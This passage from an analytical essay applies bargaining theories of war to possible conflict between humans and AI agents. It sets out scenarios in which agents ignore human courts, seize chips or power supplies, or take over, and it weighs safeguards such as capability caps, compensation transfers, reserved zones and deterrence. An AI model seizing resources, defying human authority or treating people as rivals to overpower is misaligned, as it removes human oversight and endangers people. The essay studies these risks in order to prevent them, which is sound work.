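But trade that enriches AI agents also makes them stronger. In the worked example, if trade would double future resources and a war now would prevent that, peace would be worth 0.1 + 1.8 × 0.4 = 0.82 to humans. This is more than the 0.7 from fighting, so they would wait. If the agents' new wealth also cut humans' later chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.1, peace would be worth only 0.1 + 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.46, and humans would attack.

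A court can protect people's land only while someone will enforce its rulings against the agents, and agents that gained most of the power might ignore or replace the court. The hope of future trade may not restrain them either. Fearon points out that repeated dealings can't secure cooperation when one side may be able to eliminate the other for good, because the victim can't retaliate. Rights would therefore help most while agents still needed human suppliers and customers, and people should not rely on rights alone after that.

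War also becomes harder to predict if the agents are divided. One participant in the discussion of a forum post, *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, finds a takeover plausible if a powerful, united agent doesn't care about people at all, but thinks the outcome would be hard to predict if the agents were less united or cared somewhat about people. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with many different designs to make it harder for them to act together.

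### What past conflicts over resources show

Evidence about human wars can test parts of this theory, though not its application to AI agents. Fearon thinks territory is probably the main issue states fight over, and territory often comes with resources. He also cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who argued that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

But a list of wars leaves out the disputes that people settled. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Britain and Iceland clashed over cod three times between 1958 and 1976, and their ships rammed each other, but Britain eventually accepted Iceland's 200-mile fishing limit. Britain also let the United States overtake it as an economic power without a fight.

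Scarcity alone doesn't reliably predict when people will fight over a resource. Conflict in Nigeria increased after the discovery of oil, which made the country richer, while some accounts partly blame drought for the war in Darfur. In both cases a resource became more valuable where nobody could reliably enforce ownership.

Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 is a clearer case of a power shift. The United States had supplied most of Japan's oil but cut it off that summer to restrain Japan. Japan's reserves were running down while America was rearming, so Japanese leaders expected to grow weaker with every month of peace. Within months of the attack, Japan had seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Cutting off chips or electricity to AI agents could provoke a similar reaction if the agents were able to seize supplies for themselves.

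Civil wars may be a closer comparison, because people and AI agents would share cities and infrastructure. Powell reports that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, compared with about six of 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985. After a few years of fighting, each side usually knows roughly how strong the other is, so private information can't easily explain why they keep fighting. A commitment problem can explain it, because rebels who disarm lose their means of holding the government to a deal.

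This record makes commitment problems a credible cause of war, but we can't use it to estimate how often they would lead people and AI agents to fight. Fears of decline are common, and most do not end in war. On the other hand, past powers usually rose over decades, which gave their rivals time to adjust.

### Ways to make promises hold

Verification can reduce the risk of miscalculation. Goldstein recommends better tests of AI systems' military abilities, more research into how they work, and war games. But in the worked example both sides know everything and humans still attack, so information alone cannot solve a commitment problem. Proof that AI agents were about to become stronger could even trigger an attack. Inspections are more useful for checking that either side is keeping a promise, such as a limit on new computing hardware.

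Goldstein also proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities and preventing AI systems from improving one another. This would slow the shift in power, and in the example a slow enough shift makes peace possible. A cap would be hard to maintain while companies and states race each other, because each would fear that its rivals were secretly breaking it.

Staged transfers could keep the balance of power steady while AI capabilities grew. European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. Fearon explains this practice, known as compensation, as a way to remove the motive for a preventive attack. AI agents or their owners could likewise hand over computing hardware or solar collectors as their industry expanded. If these transfers kept humans' later chance of winning above 0.57, humans in the example would have no reason to attack. But the transfers would add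 little to human power if only the agents could operate or repair the equipment.

A third party can sometimes hold both sides to a deal, as governments do for companies. This is harder between countries. The World Bank helped India and Pakistan agree to share the Indus rivers in 1960. The treaty survived several wars, but India suspended it in 2025, and the Bank had no power to prevent that. States that compete in space have no stronger enforcer to hold them to their agreements.

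No higher authority can enforce a deal between humanity and all AI systems. Other AI systems could help enforce one if they feared that agents who robbed people would rob them next, much as members of a dominant bloc might fear being excluded next. They would enforce it poorly if they shared those agents' goals. Goldstein also considers giving AI systems a place in democratic institutions, because democracies almost never fight one another. But an agent that could copy itself a billion times could outvote everyone else unless the rules prevented copies from voting.

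Reserved zones would give each side its own territory. Goldstein suggests creating a state for AI systems, perhaps in Antarctica. A clear border would make violations obvious, and the AI systems would have territory to lose. Reserving Earth for people and most of space for AI systems would apply this idea on a larger scale. But the AI systems would then receive nearly all the energy and would soon be much stronger than the people whose border they had promised to respect.

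That deal might still hold if the agents would lose more by attacking Earth than they could gain. Agents that controlled most of the Sun's output would gain so little from Earth's sunlight that permanently losing a billionth of their collectors in a war would outweigh the gain. People would then need only a very small ability to do damage to deter an attack, as long as the agents could not destroy that ability first.
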